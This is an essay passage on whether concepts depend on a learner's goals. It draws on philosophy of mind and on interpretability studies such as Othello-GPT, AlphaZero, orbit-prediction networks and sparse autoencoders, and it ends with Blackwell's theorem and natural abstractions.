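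Millikan mostly had evolution in mind, and networks don't evolve. Nicholas Shea argued in 2018 that learning from feedback can also create functions, because it preserves whatever has had good effects. He doesn't think an effect is a function just because it makes something last. A gas leak may last because the gas poisons anyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin agrees with Shea about learning, and points out that training a network keeps the combinations of weights that work and changes the others.

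Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a language model's functions depend on its training. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. A model trained only to predict text still answers "Warsaw", which is the right answer for this model because it is still what people are most likely to write. If developers have also trained the model on people's ratings of how honest and helpful its answers are, "Warsaw" is now a mistake, since those ratings favoured true answers because they were true.

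Williams leaves open the possibility that pure text predictors can represent more than text. One of them might work out the real capital as a step towards predicting what someone who knows little geography would write. Whether any model does this is an empirical question.

One difficulty for these theories is that training may not determine a single function. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, and Williams follows Shea in saying that the function of the snapping is to catch food, because food is what kept earlier frogs alive. But in the coin game, the coin and the end of the level were always in the same place. Heading for either would have earned the same reward, so it is hard to tell from the agent's history whether its internal states had the function of indicating the coin or the end of the level.

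Another difficulty is the reliance on history. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living man. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's theory his thoughts are about nothing and his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood. Shea replies that the copy's thoughts would acquire content as he learned from his surroundings, and Butlin accepts that the copy would not be an agent at first.

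In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana complains that evolution explains how the heart came to have its function but not what it means for the heart to have that function. John suggests that something has a purpose if the shortest way to describe it is as the result of optimising for that purpose. For example, the weights of a network that plays Go look almost random, but one could describe them fairly briefly as the result of training a network of a certain size to win. By this definition, a network with the same weights would have the same purposes even if lightning had produced it. But as Steve points out, the shortest description depends on what the person describing it already knows, so purposes might be relative to an observer.

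Even if teleological theories succeed, they give little support to the goal-first view. They mainly explain what a state refers to, and explain much less about why a learner weights some features more than others. They also require only functions, which a thing can have without wanting anything, as a heart does. AlexNet's internal states could have the function of indicating dogs in the same way. If having such a function is enough for a concept, a system can have concepts without goals.

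### Borrowed purposes

A defender of the goal-first view could answer that other people's goals shaped AlexNet's concepts. About 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds. It learned to distinguish Norfolk terriers from Norwich terriers because breeders cared about the difference and the people who compiled the categories included both. Nothing about photographs in general requires so many categories for dogs and so few for beetles.

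Text carries people's purposes too. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the castaways. The castaway reads "coconut" and thinks of coconuts, but the octopus has never come across one, so whatever the word means in its messages seems to come from the castaways.

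In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use a version of this story to set out the problem, but they don't accept its conclusion. They argue that giving the octopus pictures would not solve the problem, because linking the word "coconut" to an image helps only if the image is itself about coconuts, which also needs explaining. Their own solution relies partly on training with human feedback, though according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they think some models can refer to the world in limited domains without such training.

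However, human feedback is an odd remedy for borrowed meaning. It is the kind of training that most plausibly connects a model with the world, but also the kind that most obviously depends on other people's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if functions are to account for meaning from scratch, they can't depend on anybody's intentions. A hammer's function is to drive nails because people mean to use it for that. Similarly, people who rate a chatbot's answers already know what "Warsaw" means and intend to reward the truth. Training a model to predict text involves no such judgement, but on Williams's account it gives the model only the function of producing likely text.

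Whether a goal originated in the system itself matters a lot for a theory of how meaning began, but less for whether a particular system has concepts. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, but a collie's sense of where the sheep are is its own. A child who learns from her father to recognise weeds gets her grouping from his purposes, and it becomes hers when she starts using it. Hardly anybody would have many concepts if people's concepts had to come from their own goals.

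The pigeons that learned to spot cancer in X-rays are a harder case for the goal-first view. If food rewarded their correct answers, the pigeons had a goal of their own, but that goal doesn't explain why they grouped the X-rays by cancer. They would have sorted them by brightness if that had earned them the food. The experimenters' interest in cancer explains the grouping. A learner can therefore have a goal and still form a concept that doesn't come from anything in the goal itself.

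A designer's purpose also explains less about a network's concepts when nobody has labelled the data. If a network trained to predict the next weather satellite picture came to distinguish storms from fog, the designer's purpose would explain why it was given pictures of clouds, but not why it grouped them that way.

### Having something to lose

Some philosophers think that neither functions nor borrowed purposes are enough, because nothing matters to the system itself. Brian Cantwell Smith argues this in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what current machines do "reckoning", which is calculation that can be extremely impressive. He contrasts it with "judgment", which requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. Someone with judgment cares whether her idea of a thing matches the thing, and gives up the idea if it doesn't. A machine that only reckons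 manipulates representations that its users take to be about the world.

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke made a related argument in 2009, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas. They are enactivists, who think that minds arise from how living things keep themselves alive. A bacterium that swims towards sugar must keep taking in food or it will cease to exist, so sugar is good for it whether or not anybody is watching. A robot can be switched off for a year without harm. Its designer can program it to seek a charger when its battery runs low, but on their view a low battery is a problem only for the designer.

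The argument for denying concepts to machines on these grounds goes roughly as follows:

1. A system has a concept only if getting things wrong matters to the system itself.
2. Things matter to a system only if it has something at stake.
3. Trained networks have nothing at stake.

The third premise is plausible for most networks today. Training changes the weights that cause errors, but it is hard to see how this is bad for the network. Smith and the enactivists differ on the second premise, since he emphasises commitment to the world and they emphasise staying alive. The battery example is a problem for the enactivist version. If a low battery doesn't matter to the robot because a designer made it seek the charger, it is unclear why hunger should matter to an animal, since natural selection made it seek food. Froese and Ziemke can answer that an animal continually rebuilds its own body and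 a robot doesn't. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why a system must rebuild itself to have the concept of a chair.

The first premise depends partly on what "concept" means. If a concept is only a grouping that guides inference or action, a network could have one without caring about anything. Smith would say this definition leaves out what makes concepts worth having. His objection has some force against a pure text predictor, which by Williams's standard does nothing wrong when it misnames the capital of Poland. It has less force against a robot that bumps into a chair, registers the error and corrects its map of the room.

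Stakes are also a poor explanation of which concepts a learner forms. The bacterium's survival is at stake, yet it has very few concepts, if any. Physicists have a concept of neutrinos, though their lives don't depend on neutrinos. An enactivist can reply that a physicist has other things at stake, which is enough to make her a thinker who can form concepts of anything. But then having something at stake is only a condition for having concepts at all. It doesn't follow that she groups things by how they affect her needs, as the goal-first view claims.

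### The dilemma

If reducing prediction error counts as a goal, then the goal-first view covers every learner, and no experiment could count against it. Every trained network would have a goal, and so would an infant who watches a room and learns what to expect. The view would even cover the network of Saxe and colleagues, which learned the categories of animal and plant from correlated properties and is one of the best examples for the feature-first view. Supporters of the feature-first view could accept the goal-first view in this form without changing their minds about anything.

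Richard Kennaway uses an even looser definition in a comment on Nora_Ammann's *On the nature of purpose* (2021), where he calls the temperature set on a thermostat its purpose. He agrees that it was the designer's purpose first, but says that once the thermostat is installed, the purpose is physically present in it. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but a theory on which thermostats have goals needs a fuller account of how goals relate to concepts.

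If only practical goals count, the view is definite, but it has to account for systems that have none, such as AlexNet or a text predictor, which don't need anything. A defender can deny that these systems have concepts, which requires something like the argument from stakes. She can say that they borrowed their concepts, which is more plausible for breeds of dog than for clouds. Or she can accept that some concepts form without practical goals and give up the claim that all concepts serve the learner's needs.

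The feature-first view has a milder version of the same problem. If a reward or a label counts as an observed feature, then this view also covers every learner. A rat that groups wells by how much liquid they give would be grouping them by a feature, and the two views would no longer disagree about the rat.

### Ways out

The most promising solution is to say that a concept depends on a goal if a learner with the same experience but a different goal would have formed a different concept. Whether prediction is "really" a goal then matters less, because the claim that concepts depend on goals can be false either way.

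Psychologists already use a similar test on behaviour. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was pursuing a goal, and if it keeps going there, it was following a habit. Similarly, when a dieter reaches her target weight, "foods to eat on a diet" stops being a useful group, while "bread" stays as it was. But this shows only that she no longer needs her goal to keep the concept of bread. A goal could have shaped the concept years ago, so the test has to compare how learners with different goals form their concepts.

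The experiments with infants varied the pictures of cats and dogs but not the infants' goals, so they were not a test of this kind. The networks that learned leaf width and petal length come closer. They were trained on the same plants but with different targets, which seems to support the goal-first view.

However, changing a network's target is not clearly the same as changing its goal. In one sense, both plant networks had the same objective, to reduce their error. The researchers trained them to predict different measurements, and a feature-first theorist can call that a difference in the data. Rewards are a bit easier to separate from data. Researchers could put two agents in the same game and give one points for coins and the other points for keys. But the agents would soon go to different places and see different things, much as what Sam's camera recorded depended on his interests.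 A cleaner experiment would train both agents on the same recordings of play and change only the points, so that any difference in how they grouped things would come from the reward.

The answer will often be a matter of degree. A new reward might change a few groupings and leave the rest alone, so researchers would need to compare the effect of changing the goal with the effect of changing the data. Prediction needs the same treatment, because networks can be trained to predict different things. In Breakout, a network gains little from tracking the ball if it has to predict the screen, but much more if it has to predict the score. Calling prediction a goal therefore doesn't settle which features matter for it.

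A defender of the goal-first view could instead adopt Butlin's definition, on which a system has a goal only if it has learned to act for the sake of later results. This definition includes DQN and most animals but excludes AlexNet and pure text predictors. It would make the goal-first view non-trivial, but the view would be false as a claim about all concepts if even one pure text predictor has concepts. Systems that act could still form different concepts from systems that only predict. To test that, researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same data and examine the groups each had formed internally.

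## Whether trained networks form ontologies of their own

Researchers can read every number inside a trained network, so they can look for the groups it has formed without relying only on its answers. If a network was never given a list of kinds and still divides its world into things like discs, planets or trees, it has formed at least part of an ontology by itself. But a large network contains so many numbers that some will match almost anything a researcher looks for, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence of a concept.

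### Four tests

An internal state is better evidence of an ontology the more of these tests it passes:

- Labels: nobody supplied the kind as a label in training.
- Reuse: the network can use the kind in more than one task.
- Causation: changing the state changes the network's output in the way one would expect.
- Tracking: the state follows an object or a law, and not a surface cue that usually goes with it.

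People supplied AlexNet's category of Norfolk terriers through labels, so it doesn't show that the network formed an ontology of its own. A network that predicts text gets no labels, but it can learn people's categories from their sentences, so experiments with games and planets give clearer evidence.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, give an example of a system that followed a surface cue. The German word "Mehl" usually means flour, but it can also be a surname. In January 2019, they gave Google Translate a German sentence about ordering a man called Mehl to run, and it produced "We have ordered flour to run." They argued that people are born with basic distinctions, such as between objects and processes, and that it seemed infeasible for networks to build even simple ontologies from examples. That version of Google Translate is long out of date, and later experiments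 have cast doubt on the broader claim.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own turns them over to her colour, so a disc can change colour several times during a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Its input consisted only of lists of moves such as "A4" and "H6", with the 60 possible moves represented as unrelated words. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4.

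After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It had not memorised the games, since another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts the state of each square from the network's internal state. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe alone does not explain the low error rate.

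A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested causation. They altered the internal state until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. No game in the network's training led to such a board, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the altered board itself.

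The network seems to have divided up the board in its own way. Simple probes, which only compute weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, did badly at telling black discs from white ones. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Simple probes work very well if they are trained to tell "mine" from "theirs", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. This grouping makes sense for predicting both players' legal moves. Nobody had supplied these categories, and the first researchers hadn't looked for them.

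Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, so the result does not depend on one small network. Without using labelled examples, they matched what the models had learned to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Stronger models exist in 2026, but there is little reason to expect them to do worse on such a simple game.

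It is less certain that networks reuse what they have learned when given a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a network trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. They did this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.70, no better than a network that had never learned Othello. At giving different answers for different boards, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the other network.

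The Othello network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained another type of network, Mamba, to reconstruct the whole board. Even when it put some discs in the wrong places, the board it produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks had learned to distinguish boards mainly where the difference mattered for predicting the next move. If prediction counts as a goal, we would expect this on the goal-first view.

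But random labels are an odd thing to learn, and the same study contains results that look much better for the network. The researchers also trained it to answer ordinary questions about the board:

| Question about the board | Correct after learning Othello moves | Correct without learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
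| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped with questions that were not part of that training. Othello-GPT therefore passes the label and causation tests, does well on the tracking test, and partly passes the reuse test.

### Chess ideas without names

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward for winning, whereas Othello-GPT learned only which moves are legal. Unlike Othello-GPT, AlphaZero started with the board and the rules, so it did not have to discover what a bishop is. Any ontology of its own would therefore consist of ideas about strategy.

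In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a search for strategic ideas that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it considers several lines of play and rejects most of them. The researchers compared its internal states for the lines it preferred with those for the lines it rejected, and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

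Here z is the internal state, and the dot means multiplying each number in z by its weight and adding the results. They looked for lists of weights that were mostly zero, so that each candidate concept depended on a small part of the network.

Many such lists separate good lines from bad ones only by chance. To remove these, the researchers used each candidate's clearest positions to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a candidate only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. Most candidates failed this test. The researchers also discarded candidates that were no easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from games between people.

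Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then tried new positions, and all four improved. This is impressive because such players have little left to learn about chess. But four players are too few to rule out that they had just become used to AlphaZero's style.

Nobody had labelled these concepts, and both a program and some people could apply them to new positions. But all the positions were from chess, so the reuse is limited. The evidence for causation is also less direct than in Othello, because it comes mainly from teaching another learner.

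AlphaZero is a good example for the goal-first view, since its training rewarded only what helped it win. But the researchers searched for concepts by comparing lines AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, so they were bound to find concepts related to winning. If AlphaZero had also grouped positions in ways unrelated to winning, this method would have missed them.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

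Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits as well as Kepler did had also learned something like Newton's force.

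Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers took the network's answers for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. The program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a mass through cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) and did not depend on distance. When the researchers instead gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, its answers led to Newton's law in all five samples. The examples therefore contained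 enough information to find Newton's law, but the network was not using them the way somebody who knew about gravity would.

This network fails the reuse test for force, but it may have had other internal kinds that were good enough to predict positions, as Kepler did.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came partly from the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the original network and found that it had learned only a rough map, in which a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Because the network could not measure distance accurately, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

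In smaller experiments with simple waves, they measured how the error in this map depended on the amount of data, D, and the number of bins, V:

error ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random noise to the past positions during training, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

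These changes still did not produce Newton's force. What made the difference was how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how well simple probes could read off two kinds of quantity, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A little algebra suggests why. Over a short time step, Δt,

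next position ≈ 2 · (present position) − (previous position) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has everything in this formula except a, so it has to work out a from where the planet is. A network that sees a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. That also works better, since the networks with longer memories made more accurate predictions.

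Liu and colleagues have shown that networks of this type can represent force, but not that their network would pass the original test. They used only probes, so they did not establish that the network relied on its representation of force or could use it in a new task. Their simulated sun always had the same mass, whereas the sun's mass varied in the original study. They gave the network a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, so part of what the network learned was built into its design.

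The two networks learned from the same orbits and had the same objective of predicting the next position, but one formed something like Kepler's concepts and the other something like Newton's. This result is awkward for both sides of the wider dispute, because neither the goal nor the data explains the difference. The difference came from how much each network could take in at once, which has more in common with Quine's innate standards than with anything the network learned or with its goal.

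Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of their test on three commercial language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so a model could have had the concept of gravity without connecting it to the task. If successors to these older models do better, that will not settle the question either, because their training text describes Newton's law and they did not have to discover it from orbits.

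### Two networks, one skull

A network's output can look right even when its internal organisation is poor. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) showed this with very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set. The site then made random changes to the networks that generated those pictures and displayed the results. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple, although nobody had planned them. Kumar and his colleagues then trained other networks in the usual way, by gradually reducing the error, to reproduce the same pictures. The pictures these networks produced were almost identical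 to the originals.

Kumar and his colleagues changed one weight at a time in each network. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several unrelated parts of the picture. The evolved network therefore had something like a part for the mouth, while in the trained network the mouth depended on many weights that also affected other things. They call the trained network's arrangement "fractured" and "entangled".

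The trained network does badly on causation, because no single change to it has the effect one would expect if it had a concept of a mouth. It would probably do badly on reuse too, because making the same skull with its mouth open would mean starting almost from scratch.

But nothing in a single picture of a skull shows that the jaw can move separately from the rest. A network trained on thousands of faces would have had some evidence of that. The researchers suspect that large models have the same problem, but their experiment does not establish it. The Othello results are a reason to doubt it, because Othello-GPT was also trained by reducing its error, and changing its representation of one disc had just the effect one would expect.

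People's preferences guided the evolved networks at every step, although there was no fixed target. Visitors presumably liked pictures that were symmetrical or looked like something, and their tastes varied. Networks selected by a series of different people may have kept the parts that stayed useful as those tastes changed. If so, this case supports the idea that varied purposes produce better concepts than a single purpose does, but it does not show that concepts form well without any purpose.

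### Robins, penguins and language models

Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models' categories with people's, using data from classic experiments by Rosch and others. The data covered about a thousand words in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and included people's ratings of how typical each item was of its category. They tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral with up to 72 billion parameters, as well as the much older BERT.

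Each model represents a word as a list of numbers, and the researchers grouped the words whose lists were closest. The groups matched human categories much better than chance. Model size did not matter much, since some small BERT models did as well as models many times larger. But within a category, the models' representations only weakly matched people's ratings of how typical each member was. For example, "robin" was often not much closer to "bird" than "penguin" was.

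This resembles an old problem with definitions. Otsuka points out that if a fish is anything that meets a definition of "fish", an eel is just as much a fish as a trout, although people are slower to recognise it as one. The language models' concepts seem a little more like definitions, in that they capture which things belong to a category better than which are typical of it. Shani and her colleagues suggest that the models compress information more efficiently than people do, while people keep more detail that may be useful in different situations.

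Other explanations are possible. Comparing "robin" with "bird" assumes that the model uses the same representation for the word "bird" and the typical bird, but the two may differ. Many words, such as "orange", also have several meanings, and a model may need the rest of the sentence to distinguish them. Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Rayz (2021) avoided some of these problems by measuring the probabilities that earlier models assigned to whole sentences, and also found only a modest match with people's ideas of typicality.

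Shani's measurements are hard to repeat on the strongest commercial models of 2026, because the companies do not publish the models' internal numbers. In any case, a mismatch with human typicality does not show that a model lacks an ontology. People's typicality ratings depend partly on what they want from the members of a category, as the tree experts' did. A network could have sound kinds of its own without treating some birds as more typical than others.

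### Concepts or stand-ins

Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that even a network that does well on all these measures may not have concepts. He proposes that networks have "functional concept proxies", which play the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. A proxy for "tree" would help a network draw trees or find them in photographs, but it would fail in some other task where a person could use their concept of a tree.

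Boge sets a modest standard for concepts. He requires them to be fairly stable, open to revision, and able to combine with other concepts. For instance, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine its concept of that dog with two others. He also allows that some concepts need not be conscious.

His main example is a 2018 study in which David Bau and colleagues examined networks that had learned to produce realistic pictures of scenes. The researchers found units, single numbers inside the network, that became active where a tree was going to appear. When they set these units to zero, trees disappeared from the pictures, which is good evidence that the units helped cause the trees to appear. The network had learned to draw trees without anybody labelling them.

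But the same method also turned up units that produced meaningless marks, such as greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would group beds with smudges as things found in a bedroom. If the network treats the two alike, it has probably learned only which patches of colour tend to occur together.

This argument is not very strong, because a smudge can be a mistake in drawing. If a painter's brush drips, we don't conclude that she thinks bedrooms contain drips. Bau and his colleagues also removed the smudges by switching off the units responsible, and the pictures improved, which suggests that the network didn't need those units to draw beds.

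Boge has a better argument about how concepts grow. A student who at first knows only that epigenetics has something to do with genes can connect it with more ideas over the years. Boge doubts that training a network to reduce one fixed error can give it this flexibility. The orbit network fits his description well, since it could not extend what it had learned about orbits to forces. Chatbots fit it less well, because a chatbot that is told something new about beavers can combine this with what it has already learned and draw conclusions, though it may lose the new fact when the conversation ends. Boge expected that later systems might have a better claim to having concepts, particularly if they could take in several kinds of input.

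Of the four tests, a proxy passes the one for causation but falls short on the one for reuse. People's concepts also fail in some tasks, so the difference between a proxy and a concept is a matter of degree. If a concept is any grouping that guides inference or action, Boge's proxies are concepts, though narrow ones.

He also worries that a network might succeed by using features that people have no concept for. The title of his paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's posture. An "actually smart" Hans would have found something real that people could not understand. AlphaZero may be an example, but the four grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn at least some of what a network has found.

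### Whose ontology is it?

A more basic objection is that networks just turn numbers into other numbers, and the ontology exists only in the researcher's description. We can state the problem fairly precisely. Suppose we describe a network as

output = R(O(input))

where O sorts the input into kinds of things and R reasons about them. In a network with eight layers, we could say that O is the first three layers and R is the other five, or that O is the first six and R the last two. Both descriptions give exactly the right output. If nothing about the network favours one of them, it is hard to see how either could be the network's own ontology. A loose enough definition would even give an ontology to a light sensor, since it sorts the world into bright and dark.

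Probes do not remove this worry, because researchers have to decide what to look for. They found "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT with one kind of probe, and "mine" and "theirs" with another. Many researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for features without being told what they should be. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of features:

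z ≈ a₁ · d₁ + a₂ · d₂ + a₃ · d₃ + …

Each d is a feature from a long list, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the a's are zero at any one time. If networks have ontologies of their own, one might hope this method would recover them.

If a sparse autoencoder lists the features a network really uses, it ought to produce the same list every time it is trained. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same language model and the same text, changing only the random numbers at the start. Only about 30% of the features were the same in different runs when the autoencoders listed about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B. They found the same problem in three language models, though some types of autoencoder were more consistent than others. They concluded that the features are a useful way to break down the network's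 internal state rather than a complete list of what the network really uses.

Xiangchen Song and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They reported that, with suitable settings, features from different runs matched at about 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. So the disagreement between runs is partly a fault of the method. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, but researchers use similar methods on newer models, and using a larger model doesn't remove the randomness in training the autoencoder.

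A network can have structure even when its features are unstable. Two surveyors who map the same field with differently angled grids will record different coordinates for every tree but agree on which trees are close together. Similarly, "black" and "mine" are different features, but both describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them.

The causation test is the best answer to the objection, because the observer chooses the terms of the description but does not control what happens when somebody changes the network's state. Li and colleagues could have described Othello-GPT's internal state as a record of the weather, but that description would not have let them predict how changing the state would affect the network's predicted moves, as their description in terms of discs did. It is still a good objection to claims of having found the one correct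 list of a network's concepts, and the sparse autoencoder results support it there.

### Robots that made categories to win a game

The observer is less of a problem if a machine's categories are explicit from the start. In the 1990s the Belgian researcher Luc Steels designed artificial agents that built explicit categories as part of a "discrimination game". In one series of experiments, the agents viewed coloured shapes on a whiteboard through cameras. An agent picked one shape and had to find a category that fitted it but none of the other shapes in view.

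The agent starts with only raw measurements, such as a shape's colour, size and horizontal position. Suppose horizontal position runs from 0 at the left to 1 at the right, and the shapes are at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The agent has already divided this range at 0.5 into "left" and "right". If it has to pick out the shape at 0.2, "left" fails because it also fits the shape at 0.4. The agent responds to such failures by dividing a category further. If it divides "left" at 0.25, the resulting category, "far left", fits only the shape at 0.2. The agent keeps categories that prove useful in later games and eventually drops those that don't.

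These categories pass most of the tests by design. Nobody labelled them, the agent used them in many games, and they determined its answers. They do less well on tracking, because "far left" describes where something appears in the camera's view rather than what kind of object it is.

Steels's agents come closer to the goal-first view than any of the networks that learned to predict, because they made a new distinction only when they had failed at something without it. But they needed measurements to start with, and the designer had chosen those. The game also did not determine exactly where a boundary fell, because the agents always divided a range in the middle. In the example, any boundary between 0.2 and 0.4 would have worked.

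Othello-GPT formed its categories while learning to predict a whole game, and the state of nearly every square was useful for this. One of Steels's agents might record the difference between two shades of red every time it saw them, but it could still treat them as one colour if it never had to tell them apart to win.

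## Whether learners with different goals reach the same concepts

If learners with different goals end up with the same concepts, the world explains those concepts better than the goals do. Suppose a camera watches a garden bed that is equally likely to be in any of four states:

1. weedy and dry
2. weedy and wet
3. clear and dry
4. clear and wet

The camera can send only two different signals. A weeding robot has to distinguish weedy beds from clear ones, so its best code uses one signal for each. A watering robot has to distinguish wet beds from dry ones. The weeding robot's code would be useless to the watering robot, which would be right only 50% of the time, because a weedy bed is as likely to be wet as dry. The watering robot's best code would be equally useless to the weeding robot. If the camera could send four signals, it could use one for each combination of weedy or clear and wet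 or dry, and both robots would always be right.

| Code | Weeding robot is right | Watering robot is right |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 100% | 50% |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 50% | 100% |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 75% | 75% |
| {1}, {2} and {3, 4} | 100% | 75% |
| One signal for each state | 100% | 100% |

Two signals can serve both robots moderately well if one means "weedy and dry" and the other covers every other case, although neither robot would choose that grouping for itself.

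*Natural Abstraction* studies a general version of this problem, in which an agent sees the state of the world, picks one of a limited number of signals, and then has to act on the signal alone. Any way of sorting the states into groups is the best way for some goal. An agent's best groups can also change completely when it gets one more signal. For example, suppose twelve states form a grid of three rows and four columns, and the agent earns 10 points for naming the right row or 11 for naming the right column. With three signals, it should report the row and earn 10 points every time, because it could identify only three of the four columns. With four signals, it should report the column and earn 11, and its signals then carry no information about the row.

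### When one source is better for every goal

In the early 1950s the American mathematician David Blackwell showed that information source X is at least as good as source Y for every possible decision exactly when someone who received only X's signals could produce Y's signals from them. This person may merge signals or add random errors, but may not observe the world again. Statisticians call this process "garbling".

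Half of the proof is easy. If Y is a garbling of X, anyone who has X can garble it into Y and then do whatever she would have done with Y, so X can't be worse. For the other half, suppose that no garbling turns X into Y. Then Y makes possible some combination of outcomes that X does not, and some set of payoffs rewards that combination, so somebody with those payoffs would prefer Y.

If neither source makes random errors, X is better for every decision when its groups subdivide Y's. A code with one signal for each state subdivides every other code, so it suits both robots. Neither robot's own two-signal code subdivides the other's. A code can also carry more information and still be worse for a particular decision. The code {1}, {2} and {3, 4} carries 1.5 bits on average, but the watering robot does better with {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which carries 1 bit.

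Goals therefore matter most when a learner's capacity is limited. A learner that can record every state can use the same groups as other learners without losing anything, but one with less capacity has to leave out some information, and its goal determines what it can leave out without harming its performance.

The example assumes that weeds and water are unrelated, so it doesn't settle the matter for the goal-first view, even though a real garden bed has far more states than any brain could record. If nine in ten weedy beds were dry and nine in ten clear beds were wet, the watering robot could use the weeding robot's code and be right 90% of the time. When enough things in the world occur together, a short code for one goal can be a good code for many others.

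### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI theorist, thinks the world contains enough regularity of this kind for very different learners to reach much the same concepts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He defines abstracting as summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. This summary usually needs far fewer numbers than a full description, and he thinks science could not work as it does if this weren't often true.

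A box of gas is the standard example of different goals leading to the same concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer needs little more than its pressure, volume and temperature to predict how hard it will push on a piston a minute from now. Collisions scramble nearly all other information about the molecules. A diver needs air for a different purpose but would keep the same three numbers.

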